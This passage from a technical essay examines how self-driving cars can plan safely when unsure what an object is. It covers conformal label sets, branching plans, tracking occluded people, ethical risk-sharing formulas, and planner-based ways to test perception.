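When the planner looked only three seconds ahead, the scores were 0.72, 0.64 and 0.70. The standard errors are about 0.04 to 0.06, so chance is unlikely to explain HAICU's lead over Trajectron++ at eight seconds, but it could explain HAICU's lead over the constant-speed forecast. In a later run with the same settings, HAICU scored 0.73.

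A more serious weakness of the experiment is that nuPlan does not supply class probabilities, so HAICU had none to use while the car was driving. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this. They had trained both models on the Tokyo data, which does include class probabilities, and HAICU may have learned something useful from them, but the two models also differ in other ways. According to Ivanovic and colleagues, Trajectron++ has separate components for each class, whereas HAICU uses the same components for all classes. On the Tokyo data, the version of HAICU that received only the most likely label already beat Trajectron++ by 11 centimetres, almost twice the further improvement from adding the probabilities. That version would have been a fairer baseline in nuPlan. The result is good evidence for HAICU as a forecasting model, but weak evidence that passing on class probabilities helps.

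The planner was also designed to handle other vehicles, so the scores are weak evidence of how it would perform around pedestrians. It keeps the car out of regions where another vehicle might be, so that the probability of avoiding a collision meets a set minimum, but this minimum applies to each vehicle and each time step separately. If the designers chose 99%, the guarantee would allow a risk of up to 10% from one vehicle over the ten steps of a plan. The real risk would usually be much lower because the car replans constantly, but a passer-by would want a limit on the total risk, which this guarantee does not provide.

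The study does show that a planner can benefit more from a good estimate of uncertainty than from an accurate position. In nuPlan, HAICU's best guesses eight seconds ahead were less accurate than either rival's, yet the car drove best with them. Shah and colleagues attribute this to better calibration. But by the usual measure, the average gap between stated and observed frequencies, HAICU and Trajectron++ were equally well calibrated at eight seconds (0.13 each), and HAICU was slightly worse at three. HAICU's advantage was that it gave more probability to where the vehicles actually went while spreading its predictions over a smaller area. The smaller area alone does not explain the better driving, since shrinking Trajectron++'s regions to a quarter of their area raised its score only from 0.56 to 0.58. Its regions were probably often in the wrong place, as when it failed to predict a vehicle's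 right turn.

### A set of labels with a guarantee

All of these methods need probabilities that match how often each label is correct, and the Lyft data shows how large the mismatch can be. Suppose an overconfident classifier gives the woman a probability of 0.99 for "unknown object", 0.008 for "pedestrian" and 0.002 for "bicycle". The weighted risk falls to 0.09%, well under the limit, so the car maintains its speed.

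Conformal prediction is a statistical method that avoids relying on the stated probabilities. It replaces the single label with a set of labels and promises that the set will contain the true one at a chosen rate, say 90%. Fu and Chen (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Vision-based Risk Object Identification via Conformal Risk Tube Prediction*, set out the steps, which are simple:

1. Collect objects whose true class is known and which played no part in training, for example 99 of them.
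2. Give each an error score, which is 1 minus the probability the classifier gave to its true class.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.70.
4. For a new object, keep every label whose error score would be 0.70 or less, which means every label with a probability of at least 0.30.

With her original probabilities, the woman's set is "unknown object" and "pedestrian". The guarantee holds because, if she resembles the 99 test objects, her score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The guarantee holds even if the classifier is overconfident, because confident mistakes produce scores close to 1, which lower the probability required to include a label and make the sets larger.

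In *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps*, Sundarsingh, Li and colleagues (2026) used such sets to steer a simulated ground robot that had to stay 4 metres from people but only half a metre from trees. The robot divided its surroundings into squares, kept a set of possible labels for each, and planned as if the label with the strictest requirement were correct. In one run, trees partly hid a person, and the map's most likely label for that square was "tree". The set also included "person", so the robot kept the distance required for people.

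With a target of 90%, the robot reached its goal without coming too close to anything in 59 of 61 trips, compared with 40 for a planner that used only the most likely label. When the sets were built from the map's own probabilities without calibration, the robot succeeded in 77% of trips, so much of the gain came from the calibration. The robot travelled 72 metres on average with calibrated sets and 49 with the most likely label.

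### What the guarantee covers

That study's guarantee is stronger than the one for a single object. The researchers scored each practice environment by the worst labelling error anywhere on the map, at any time and along any of the paths they tried. So in at least 90% of new environments, the set of possible labels for each square the sensors have measured should include the true one throughout the trip.

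The guarantee does not cover a person whom the sensors never registered, because the map treats a square without measurements as empty. It also assumes that nothing moves and that the new environment comes from the same source as the practice environments. When Sundarsingh and colleagues varied the number and position of the trees and changed the light from midday to dusk and dawn, the share of environments in which every true label was included fell from 90% to 80%. The trees had more effect than the light. The robot still completed 93% of its trips, but it could no longer rely on the promised rate for its maps. A car that goes from a dry city to a snowy one has the same problem, and the method itself gives no warning of it.

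The rate is also an average, so it can look good while being much worse for children, just as an overall miss rate can. Engineers can calibrate each class separately, which Wang and Dobriban (2026) suggest as an extension of their work in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*. But that requires enough known examples of each class, and some classes, such as wheelchair users, are scarce in driving data.

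Having few examples also limits how strong the guarantee can be. With 99 labeled examples, the strongest guarantee the method can give is 99%, unless it includes every label. Guaranteeing at most one error in a million cases takes about a million examples, all collected under the conditions in which the car will drive.

### Choosing an action from a set

The robot's rule, to plan for the worst label in the set, is easy to apply and easy to inspect. It ignores everything outside the set, however, and at a 95% rate one set in twenty leaves out the truth. Wang and Dobriban show that the best protection against the worst average loss is to add a penalty for this. If α is the permitted rate of misses, the loss to minimise is

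worst loss inside the set + α × (worst loss outside − worst loss inside)

where the second term counts only if the loss outside is larger.

With the costs from the three-action table in the discussion of cost matrices, the penalty changes the car's choice when α is 5% and the set contains only "nobody there". Without the penalty, the car plans for the worst label in the set and holds speed, at an expected loss of 0. With it, holding speed scores 5, braking hard 1 and slowing to look again about 0.35, so the car slows. In a simple test on street photographs, where software chose one action per picture, the rule with the penalty led to lower losses than the rule without it once the permitted miss rate reached about 3%.

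The penalty doesn't fix the opposite problem, which is that a planner using sets alone would brake hard far too often. A set doesn't record how likely each label is, so once it includes "person", the car must brake hard whether the classifier gave that label 6% or 94%. Slowing had a lower expected loss than braking hard for probabilities up to about 18%. A set is most useful as a check on probabilities that nobody fully trusts.

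### Objects that may not exist

Sometimes the system is unsure whether an object exists at all. Radar in particular produces many false detections, and a planner that treats them all as real will keep braking unnecessarily. *Tackling Existence Probabilities of Objects with Motion Planning for Automated Urban Driving* (Taş and Stiller, 2020) proposes planning for both possibilities at once. The planner computes one route that ignores the uncertain object and a more cautious one that reacts to it, and both must begin with the same short stretch. The more likely the object is to exist, the more that shared stretch resembles the cautious route. Whatever the probability, the car must be able to stop before reaching the object. The paper reports no experiments.

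Phiquepal and Toussaint (2026), in *Optimizing Trajectory-Trees in Belief Space*, tested a design of this kind in simulation. Each plan follows a single course of action for the first second, then splits into one branch for each way the uncertainty might be resolved. On a road where 90% of the detected obstacles were false, the car avoided all the real ones. Its average penalty for swerving, hard braking and lost speed was 0.56, compared with 0.95 when it treated every obstacle as real. With perfect knowledge, the penalty would have been 0.35.

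They also simulated pedestrians who might or might not cross. The table gives the car's average speed in miles per hour.

| Pedestrians per kilometre | Share who cross | Car assumes the nearest one will cross | Car plans for both | Perfect knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 5% | 17 | 24 | 28 |
| 80 | 1% | 11 | 19 | 28 |
| 80 | 5% | 10 | 16 | 22 |
| 80 | 25% | 6 | 9 | 9 |

The branching car went faster and could still stop for anyone who crossed. The crossing probabilities affected only how gently it drove in the meantime, so a wrong probability would have made the ride slower or rougher but would not have prevented a stop. This makes branching plans more robust than a limit on the calculated risk, where an overconfident classifier can keep the car from slowing. None of these studies tested branches for different classes, such as "pedestrian" and "post", but the same method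 should work for them.

The car can't put off the decision forever. *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC* (2025) says that branching too early risks committing to the wrong possibility, and calculates the last moment when every branch is still open. If the woman is 40 metres ahead and the car is doing 30 mph on a dry road, it can hold its speed for about another second and still stop before reaching her. On a wet road, where braking can take up to twice the distance, it has to start slowing almost at once. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review, describes newer planners that choose the branching time and the path together.

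The number of branches can also become unmanageable. For pedestrians along a straight road, only the nearest one who crosses matters, so four pedestrians need five branches. Obstacles that may or may not exist can occur in any combination, so two need four branches and ten need 1,024. But Phiquepal and Toussaint found that two branches gave most of the benefit of five on the pedestrian road.

### Remembering what has gone out of view

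The Cruise robotaxi dropped its track of the woman after another car hit her, and the Waymo in San Francisco drove off while KitKat was underneath it. Both cars needed a way to keep believing in something they could no longer detect. The principle is that an empty reading counts as evidence only if the sensors would have found the object had it been there. If p is the probability that the object is in a certain place and m is the chance that the sensors would miss it there, then after a reading that finds nothing

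new p = (p × m) ÷ (p × m + 1 − p)

Suppose p is 95%. On open road, where the sensors miss an object 5% of the time, one empty reading lowers p to 49% and a second lowers it to about 5%, provided the misses are independent. Underneath the car, where there are no sensors, the miss rate m is 1, so p stays at 95% however long the car waits. The car then needs other evidence before it moves, such as a detection of the cat coming out or a check by a remote worker.

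A person or animal may move while hidden. The map in Sundarsingh and colleagues' study keeps the last probabilities for any square the robot cannot measure, which works for trees but not for a pedestrian behind a van. The region where she might be has to grow for as long as she is hidden. After two seconds at a walking pace of 1.5 metres a second, she could be up to 3 metres from where she was last seen.

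Planners can also allow for people they have never detected. Taş and Stiller place an imaginary vehicle at the edge of the visible area and make sure the car could stop for it. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) plans for the future the software expects, but accepts a path only if there is a safe fallback in case something else happens. Fu and Chen add "phantom boxes" to hidden parts of the camera image so their software can assign a risk to whatever might be there. The software still did worst on hidden hazards, covering the whole dangerous period for 83% of them, compared with 85–88% for the other kinds.

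A less speculative use of memory is to decide where to look again. The method in *Check Your Blind Spots* also re-examines places where it confirmed an object in the previous frame. In one example, the first pass missed a car parked partly in the lane, with a person at its open boot, and the planner maintained the vehicle's speed. The second pass found the parked car, and the planner slowed the vehicle.

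### Correcting a label that makes no sense

A human driver who sees every car ahead change lanes will suspect an obstacle before seeing one. In *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning*, Kimbrell, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote rules that reason this way and ran them on top of a neural network in a simulator. If several vehicles change lanes in the same place and no junction explains it, the rules infer an obstacle there. If traffic is flowing across a junction, they infer that the car's own light is red, even if the camera software reports otherwise. In one simulated town, the rules raised the share of red lights the system recognised from 61% to 99%.

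The rules also found every obstruction in another test, but that result means little because every frame contained an obstruction with other cars steering around it. A program that always reported an obstacle would have done equally well. A harder test used animals, which were absent from the network's training data and which the network never detected on its own. With the rules, the system found 29% of them in one town and 33% in another, without false alarms.

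The rules depend on other traffic, so they probably would not have helped Elaine Herzberg, who was crossing a road at night. The published accounts mention no other cars swerving to avoid her. A car can safely use the rules to be more cautious, for instance by treating a light as red, but it would be risky to let it use them to be less cautious, such as by overruling the detection of a person because the cars ahead drove on.

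The animal test also shows that the methods described so far can't represent an object outside their list of classes. Class probabilities must add up to 1, so a classifier that wasn't trained on kangaroos has to divide the probability among pedestrians, cars and other known classes. A conformal set can't include an unlisted label either. Kimbrell and colleagues therefore had the network produce a separate measure of how little evidence it had for any class, and a high value triggered the rules. The system did not find more of the animals because this measure missed some of them. Until such measures improve, the safest way to handle an unfamiliar object is to allow for the possibility that it will move like a person.

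### Planners that stop moving

Every method here adds possibilities that the car must account for, and with enough of them no movement is acceptable. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. A planner is less likely to freeze if it uses probabilities to ignore remote possibilities, but this exposes people to errors in those probabilities.

Shah and colleagues measured the trade-off by changing the size of the uncertain regions in HAICU's predictions. Shrinking them to a quarter of their size raised the car's progress from 60% to 70% of an expert's and cut the time to collision from 3.2 to 2.3 seconds. Enlarging them fivefold lowered the overall score from 0.73 to 0.64 and also cut the time to collision, to 2.0 seconds. More cautious forecasts therefore didn't reliably make the drive safer, although the figures are noisy.

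Some caution is unnecessary, and better estimates can remove it. Fu and Chen's software gives a brake alert only if an object is within 10 metres and looks risky. It labels an object risky above one threshold and safe below another, and leaves it undecided in between, which reduces flicker between the two labels. In scenes with several hazards, the software gave 28 alerts on average, while a rule based on distance alone gave 54. The correct average was 22. These scenes were simulated, and the software was given perfect detection boxes. With a real detector, the share of hazards the software covered in such scenes fell by 10 percentage points.

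When Sundarsingh and colleagues' robot finds no acceptable path, it moves around to get a better look at the squares it is unsure about. If that fails, the researchers suggest lowering the promised success rate until a path exists. This keeps the robot moving but exposes people nearby to more risk when the robot is least sure what they are. On a public road, a better fallback would be to creep forward at a speed from which the car can always stop, or to ask a remote worker. If a company does let its software lower the success rate, it should set a minimum in advance and record each reduction.

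### Driving models that pass on no label

The methods above assume that the planner receives a list of objects. A fully end-to-end model like Tesla's may have no such list. This removes the most obvious fault of the older design, since nothing forces the network to discard a 40% chance that an object is a person. The network might learn to slow for anything that looks even slightly like a pedestrian.

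An end-to-end network might also fail to learn this, and the failure would be hard to detect. Ivanovic and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that models that detect, track and predict in one step account for class probabilities only implicitly, which makes it difficult to examine how doubt about an object's class affects the forecast. With HAICU, an engineer can set an object's probability of being a pedestrian to 100% and see how the forecast changes, but an end-to-end network has no such number to set. It may also have no explicit track to maintain when someone disappears under the bumper, so it would remember that person only if its training happened to produce that ability.

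Some of the methods can still work after the change. Conformal prediction needs only a model's output and a record of what happened, so engineers could apply it to a forecast such as "something will be in this lane within two seconds" without identifying the object. Fu and Chen's software already works partly this way, because it calibrates how risky each object is and when, rather than its class. The requirement that the car can always stop is also easy to keep if a separate system checks each proposed path, as Waymo's does. But that system needs its own estimate of what is on the road, and if it relies on the same cameras and training data as the driving network, it may miss the same people.

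## How should risk be shared among people the machine may have misread?

Almost any path a car takes moves risk from one person to another. Giving a cyclist more room brings the car closer to oncoming traffic, and braking hard for a pedestrian endangers whoever is behind. Therefore, even a planner with good estimates of every risk needs a way to decide whose safety comes first when it can't improve everyone's.

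One of the most detailed answers comes from the Technical University of Munich. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) presents a planner that combines several ideas of fairness in one formula. Geisslinger's dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), corrects part of the formula and reports fuller tests.

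### How the planner chooses a path

The planner repeats four steps ten times a second:

1. It generates many possible paths for the next two seconds and estimates the risk that each would impose on every road user it has detected.
2. It sorts the paths into four levels: physically impossible, leading to a collision, above a maximum acceptable risk, and valid.
3. It calculates a cost for each path in the best level that contains any.
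4. It follows the path with the lowest cost until the next round.

For a valid path, the cost includes risk, comfort and progress. If no path is valid, the planner minimises the risk cost alone.

Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do:

R = p × H

Harm runs from 0 to 1 and stands for the probability of at least a serious injury. It depends mainly on how abruptly the collision changes a person's speed:

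Δv = (other party's mass ÷ combined mass) × closing speed

H = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁ × Δv − c_area))

The researchers fitted the constants to US crash data, separately for people inside a vehicle and people without one. The last constant accounts for which part of a vehicle is hit. A person's risk on a given path is the highest value R reaches along it.

Three principles then turn everyone's risks into costs. Geisslinger shows with invented choices between two people that each can go wrong on its own.

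| Principle | Cost | An odd choice it would make alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest total risk | B = average of everyone's R | One person has a 50% chance of the worst harm and the other has none, although both could instead have a 50% chance of harm of 0.6. |
| Equality | E = average difference in R between any two people | Both certainly suffer the worst harm, although one could instead have a 10% chance of harm of 0.1 and the other none. |
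| Protecting the worst-off | M = (largest H)^γ | Both are certain to suffer harm of 0.5 or 0.6, although each could instead have a 50% chance of the worst harm. |

The exponent γ reduces M to about the same size as the other costs. A fourth term gives a discount for responsibility. Each person gets a number r between 0 and 1 for how responsible they are for the danger, and D is the sum of everyone's r × R. For n people, the full formula is

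risk cost = w_B × B + w_E × E + w_M × M − (w_B ÷ n) × D

where the w's are weights. The versions of the 2022 paper differ on the last term. One subtracts w_B × B, apparently by mistake, which would cancel the total-risk term altogether. The version that Geisslinger and colleagues posted in July 2022 subtracts w_B × D, as the text describes, but does not divide by n. That omission matters because, with four people, the total-risk part of the formula would reward the car for endangering anyone whose r was above 0.25. Geisslinger's dissertation adds the division, so that part can never reward raising someone's risk.

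The equality term can still favor plans that make someone less safe. If it has more than half the weight given to total risk, the combined penalty for total risk and inequality falls when the safest person's risk rises, even if nobody else becomes safer. The 2022 paper tested equal weights, which have this fault. Goodall suggests avoiding it by making the penalty for a risk rise faster than the risk's probability. A high risk to one person would then count for more than the same total risk spread over many people, but making someone less safe would never reduce the penalty.

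### Two thousand simulated drives

The 2022 test compared the fair planner with a selfish one, which accounted for only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which did not account for risk. In 2,000 simulated scenarios, the fair planner exposed other road users to lower risks than the selfish one did, while the risks to its own passengers were similar. Geisslinger later repeated the comparison using weights from a survey (0.53 for total risk, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for the worst-off). The table shows the total estimated harm from all simulated collisions.

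| Planner | Own car | Pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users | Other vehicles | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 12.30 | 7.75 | 8.63 | 28.68 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.41 | 3.16 | 15.54 |
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 1.58 | 4.00 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 0.89 | 4.61 | 20.24 |
| Worst-off only | 16.26 | 5.10 | 6.55 | 27.91 |
| Combined, survey weights | 9.48 | 1.50 | 4.23 | 15.21 |

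The combined planner reduced harm to vulnerable road users by 56% compared with the selfish one. Geisslinger describes this as a shift of harm to the car itself, but harm to people in other vehicles rose by 1.07, about twice the increase of 0.51 for the car's own passengers. Compared with minimising total risk alone, the combination reduced harm to vulnerable road users by only another 0.08 and raised total harm by 0.31. The rule meant to protect the worst-off harmed vulnerable road users more than the selfish planner did, probably because it doesn't account for how likely each harm is.

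The limit on acceptable risk had a larger effect on total harm. Setting it at ten in a million cut the combined planner's total from 15.21 to 12.00 and changed little about how the harm was divided among the groups. A stricter limit of one in a million raised the total to 12.73. Geisslinger attributes this to the simulation, in which other road users follow fixed paths and will drive into a car that slows down. Many scenarios were also deliberately dangerous, and there were few collisions, so small differences in the table may be due to chance. The researchers left the responsibility term out of both tests because the other road users could not react.

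### The same object as a car and as a cyclist

The planner accounts for uncertainty about where someone will go, but not about what kind of road user they are. Geisslinger acknowledges that it leaves out uncertainty from detection and other parts of the software. Yet the label affects the formula by determining which harm constants apply, what mass the planner assumes and which traffic rules the person is supposed to follow.

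Suppose the car is travelling at 15 metres a second (about 34 mph) and approaching something from behind that is moving at 5 metres a second near the edge of the car's lane. Another car is approaching in the opposite lane. The planner can route the car close to the object, with a 20-in-a-million chance of hitting it and a 1-in-a-million chance of hitting the oncoming car. If it routes the car wide, the chance of hitting each is 5 in a million.

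If the object is a car as heavy as the one behind it, a collision would change each car's speed by 5 metres a second. If it is a cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle, and the car behind weighs 1,500 kg, a collision would change the cyclist's speed by 9.4 metres a second and the car's by only 0.6. For illustration, let the harm from hitting a car ahead be 0.02 to the people in each car, the harm from hitting a cyclist be 0.3 to the cyclist and none to the passengers, and the harm from hitting the oncoming car be 0.2 to the people in both cars.

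| Label and path | Risk to the object | Risk to own passengers | Risk to oncoming car | Total (per million) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car, pass close | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | **1.2** |
| Car, pass wide | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Cyclist, pass close | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 6.4 |
| Cyclist, pass wide | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | **3.5** |

The planner passes close if the label is "car" and wide if it is "cyclist". The equality term favours the same path in each case, and the worst-off term does not distinguish between the paths, because the greatest possible harm is the same on both. A cyclist mistaken for a car therefore faces four times the risk they would face with the right label. The wrong label also weakens the limit on acceptable risk. A limit of 5 in a million should rule out the close pass, but the planner calculates a risk of only 0.4 in a million.

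A planner can fix this by averaging the harm over the possible labels, weighted by their probabilities, as class-weighted prediction does for movement. In this example, the wide path has the lower total risk whenever the chance that the object is a cyclist exceeds about 26%. A planner that receives only the most likely label would pass close until that chance reached 50%.

### Less protection for people who break the rules

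The responsibility term reduces the weight of a person's risk if they helped create the danger. The planner works out the area each road user could reach without breaking traffic rules, and counts them as responsible for any possible collision outside it. Geisslinger and colleagues argue that it is fair for those who create a risk to bear more of it, and that people can rely on each other in traffic only if they generally follow the rules. They also worry that pedestrians will step in front of driverless cars because they know the cars will stop. The planner gives drivers' risk slightly less weight even when they behave well, because their vehicles bring most of the danger to the road.

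The discount could remove the protection the cyclist gets from being labeled correctly. If the cyclist in the example is breaking a rule and r is 0.8, the weighted total becomes 1.6 for passing close and 2.3 for passing wide. Based on total risk alone, the car would pass close, as it did when it mistook the cyclist for a car. With the survey's weights, the equality term, which has no discount, would still keep the car on the wide path, but it would not if a designer gave equality very little weight.

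A more serious problem is that the discount also applies when nobody else is at risk. The planner adds the risk cost to the costs of discomfort and delay, so giving a pedestrian's safety less weight makes saving time relatively more important. If a lone pedestrian is at risk and the passenger is in no danger, then with the survey's weights, and leaving out the worst-off term, each unit of the pedestrian's risk adds 0.385 to the risk cost, but only 0.173 when r is 0.8. Getting a passenger there sooner doesn't justify putting a pedestrian in more danger, even if someone who crosses in the wrong place deserves less protection than an innocent bystander.

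A planner also has very little information about why someone broke a rule. A person crossing mid-block may be a small child, or confused or ill. Geisslinger and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian "being pursued and running for his life" and accept that the software could not distinguish this from carelessness. The dissertation adds that a driver who is avoiding a vehicle the car can't detect may wrongly appear responsible. Elaine Herzberg did break a rule when she crossed in Tempe, but Uber's software classified her as a vehicle for part of that time. A planner that factored in responsibility would have applied the rules for vehicles to her, so its estimate of her responsibility would have depended on the same error that put her in danger.

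The deterrence argument is weak for such people. A three-year-old will not behave differently because of a cost function, and an adult can respond to the discount only if someone has told them about it. Exempting children would help, but the software would have to recognise them reliably, and detectors miss children more often than adults. An exemption might also conflict with the German ethics code, which forbids distinguishing between people by age.

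A simpler repair is to set r to zero for everyone without a vehicle around them. Developers who want to keep the discount could multiply it by the probability that the person is responsible. If that probability is 50%, the cyclist's r falls from 0.8 to 0.4, and the car passes wide even if it considers only total risk. Developers should also apply the discount only when one person's safety conflicts with another's, never to save time. Without the discount, a car might swerve towards someone on the pavement to avoid a careless pedestrian. A rule against driving onto an occupied pavement would prevent this without reducing anyone's protection on the road.

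### What the official guidelines ask for

In its 20 recommendations from 2020, the European Commission's expert group treated crash dilemmas as an extreme case of managing risk and called for shared ethical principles to guide how cars distribute risk. The group also asked for measures to correct inequalities in vulnerability, which supports the planner's separate harm estimates for people outside vehicles.

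The group's support for the responsibility discount is weaker. Geisslinger links the discount to a recommendation on attributing culpability fairly, but that recommendation is about who is culpable for how automated vehicles behave. It aims to prevent both impunity and scapegoating, and does not imply that a car should protect a careless pedestrian less.

The German code may be harder to satisfy, because it seems to allow programming to reduce injuries only if everyone's risk falls equally. Geisslinger considers this condition met. In the simulations, however, the combined planner cut harm by 81% for vulnerable road users, 51% for other vehicles and 23% for its own passengers, compared with the standard planner. The European recommendation to correct inequalities in vulnerability requires unequal reductions, so it would conflict with a strict reading of the German condition. The European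 approach seems better, because people on foot start with much less protection.

Neither document gives a number for the maximum acceptable risk. According to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025), UN and EU rules require the absence of "unreasonable" risk, while Germany's regulation sometimes seems to assume no risk. No moving car could meet a zero-risk standard.

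### The risk as others experience it

In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) object that the Munich planner calculates risk only from the car's point of view. They wrongly claim that it ignores differences in how severe a collision would be for each party, since its harm formula includes mass and protection. But they are right that it ignores what other people know about the car. A driver may be unable to predict what the car will do because it is in their blind spot, even if the car can predict the driver's movements very well.

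Their own planner estimates two risks for each encounter. One uses the car's uncertainty about the other road user, and the other uses that road user's uncertainty about the car. An "egoistic" setting minimises only the first, an "altruistic" setting only the second, and a "collective" setting their average. The researchers ran all three in 683 simulated scenarios of junctions, merging and motorway traffic. Compared with the egoistic setting, the collective one raised the car's risk by 7.5–8.7% and lowered the risk to each other road user by 8.4–22.3%. The altruistic setting produced the highest overall risk because it put the car in so much danger.

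Someone who steps into the road without noticing the car can't easily predict what it will do. The collective planner would therefore become more careful, whereas the responsibility discount could make the Munich planner less careful. The collective planner's response is clearly better when that person is a child or a confused adult.

Overestimating what others have noticed could also make the car dangerous. When the researchers set the planner to assume that other drivers could predict the car's motion well, the car accelerated into a narrow gap between two of them. When they lowered that predictability, it slowed and merged behind them. They set these levels of uncertainty by hand because models that estimate them are still at an early stage. The planner's severity estimate also depended only on the speeds and on which parts of the two road users touched, so the tests do not show how it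 would respond to uncertainty about whether someone was a cyclist.

### Can a formula settle it?

Some critics doubt that any formula of this kind can be fair. According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (Kirchmair and Paulo, 2023) argues that the Munich planner takes some principles out of context and that these principles can directly oppose each other. John Rawls, for example, proposed giving priority to the worst-off when designing a society's basic institutions, not when making individual driving decisions. Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* argues that the right judgement depends so heavily on context that engineers may be unable to know it in advance.

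These are good reasons to distrust precise weights, but, as with cost matrices, leaving out the formula does not avoid the choice of how to share risk. The standard planner did not account for fairness, and it did five times as much harm to vulnerable road users as the combined one. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) proposes judging planned paths by the reasons people have in everyday traffic, such as legality, efficiency and comfort. That may make a planner's choices easier to explain, but someone still has to decide which reasons matter most.

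Geisslinger's survey tried to let the public choose the weights. Participants answered nine questions, each a choice between two ways of distributing probabilities and harms between two anonymous people. The formula could reproduce all nine answers for 80.6% of the 247 participants, compared with about 7% for random answers, so the three principles seem to capture much of how people think about such choices. The weights are less trustworthy because four in five participants were men, most were young, and opinions varied so widely that Geisslinger calls the average a compromise, not a consensus.

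Larger studies suggest more agreement about the general approach. *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving* (Krügel and Uhl, 2025) surveyed almost 11,000 people in eight countries and found very similar preferences. In every country, the vast majority did not simply minimise the probability of an accident. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2022) found that people in Germany were willing to accept some risk themselves to benefit others. That counts against the common assumption that buyers will insist on cars that put their occupants first, although people may be less willing to buy a car that shares risk than to endorse one in a survey.

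Lab Manager's *To Crash or Swerve?* describes a study of how people want a car to act when it doesn't know the odds, which surveys with exact probabilities can't show. The study found that people tend to prefer a default action, staying in the lane and braking, even when it doesn't minimise the expected loss. This preference makes sense when a car is unsure whom it has detected, because a swerve based on a wrong label can endanger someone who was otherwise safe. In the passing example, the car could slow down and stay behind the object until the oncoming car has gone. If nobody is close behind, that lowers the risk to all three parties whether the object is a car or a cyclist, and delays the passengers by a few seconds.

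## How can the response to doubtful identity be tested?

A car that slows down for an object it can't identify has responded well to its uncertainty, but the usual accuracy scores don't reflect this because they measure only whether the software's labels are correct. If a detector misses a man on a bench behind a fence and a woman stepping off the kerb with a pushchair, each counts as one miss, although only the second is likely to kill anyone. Eliminating a hundred harmless misses improves the score without making the car safer.

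### Scoring an error by its effect on the plan

A more useful score comes from running the planner twice on the same scene, once with a correct list of objects and once with the perception software's list. The more the two plans differ, the worse the error. Missing the man on the bench scores zero because the plan stays the same, but missing the woman changes the plan from slowing down to holding 30 mph.

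Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020) turned this idea into a formula in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*. Their planner gives a probability p to every place x where the car might be at each future moment t. The score is

Σ p(x, t | true objects) × ln [p(x, t | true objects) ÷ p(x, t | detected objects)]

added up over all places and moments. Suppose there are only two options, and that with the correct list the planner gives slowing down 90% and holding speed 10%. If the detector misses the woman and the two figures swap, the score is 1.76. If the detector finds her but places her slightly too far away, and the figures become 80% and 20%, the score is only 0.04.

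The researchers then looked for scenes in which their plan-based score and a standard accuracy score ranked mistakes differently, and asked people to judge which mistakes were worse. People agreed with the plan-based score 79% of the time.

The score depends on the quality of the planner used to compute it. If a planner would drive past a pedestrian at 30 mph even after detecting her, failing to detect her leaves the plan unchanged and doesn't worsen the score. A needless stop can also score as badly as a failure to stop, because both change the plan. Developers can avoid these problems by simulating each plan among the real objects and adding up the harm it does, using costs for each action like those in the discussion of cost matrices.

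### Confidence before the last safe moment

Vassilev and colleagues, at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tie perception to driving in a simpler way. In their main stop-sign tests, a simulated car approaches at 30 mph. The average probability from the five vision models must reach 0.75 before the car is 25.55 metres away, its stopping distance on a dry road, and must not fall below 0.75 after that. The researchers ran 972 combinations of weather, light and obstruction, then 1,056 more that included more severe conditions. Many of the tests went well, but the table shows four that did not.

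| Scene | Average probability at 25.55 metres | Closer to the sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear day, parked ambulance partly hides the sign | About 0 | Passes 0.75 only within 13.55 metres |
| Rainy night, same ambulance | About 0 | Reaches 0.68, falls to 0.55, then passes 0.75 at about 12.55 metres |
| Heavy rain and fog, low sun, tree partly covers the sign | 0.70 | Passes 0.75 at 19.55 metres, drops again, and recovers for good at about 8 metres |
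| Clear day, someone has altered the sign's colour and texture | 0.40 | Drops sharply several times |

At 30 mph a car covers 13.4 metres during a one-second reaction time, so in the first scene it would have barely begun to brake when it reached the sign.

With the altered sign, the average fell to 0.15 at about 32 metres, and the five models largely agreed. Engineers often use disagreement between models as a warning that perception is unreliable, but here the models made the same error, so that check would have given no warning.

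These tests did not include a planner, so "unsafe" means unsafe for a car that waits for a probability of 0.75. A planner that accounted for how much harm each mistake could cause would begin to slow the car at a much lower probability, and could have stopped it in time at 0.70 or 0.40. In the ambulance scenes, the planner would have had almost nothing to act on, and only a map or a rule about what hidden areas might contain could have helped. Tests have to include the planner and the brakes to show which of these failures would lead to a collision.

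### Replaying a crash

The most direct test of a whole system is to give new software the sensor recordings from an old crash and check what it decides. This is good at catching known faults that return, which can happen when a change to one part of the software undoes a repair to another. A developer can therefore replay the recordings of every past crash and near miss before each release.

A recorded drive is a reliable test of new software only until the software does something different from what the car did in the recording. If it brakes earlier, for example, the recorded images show the road from places the car would not have reached yet. Developers then have to recreate the scene in a simulator and guess how other road users would have reacted.

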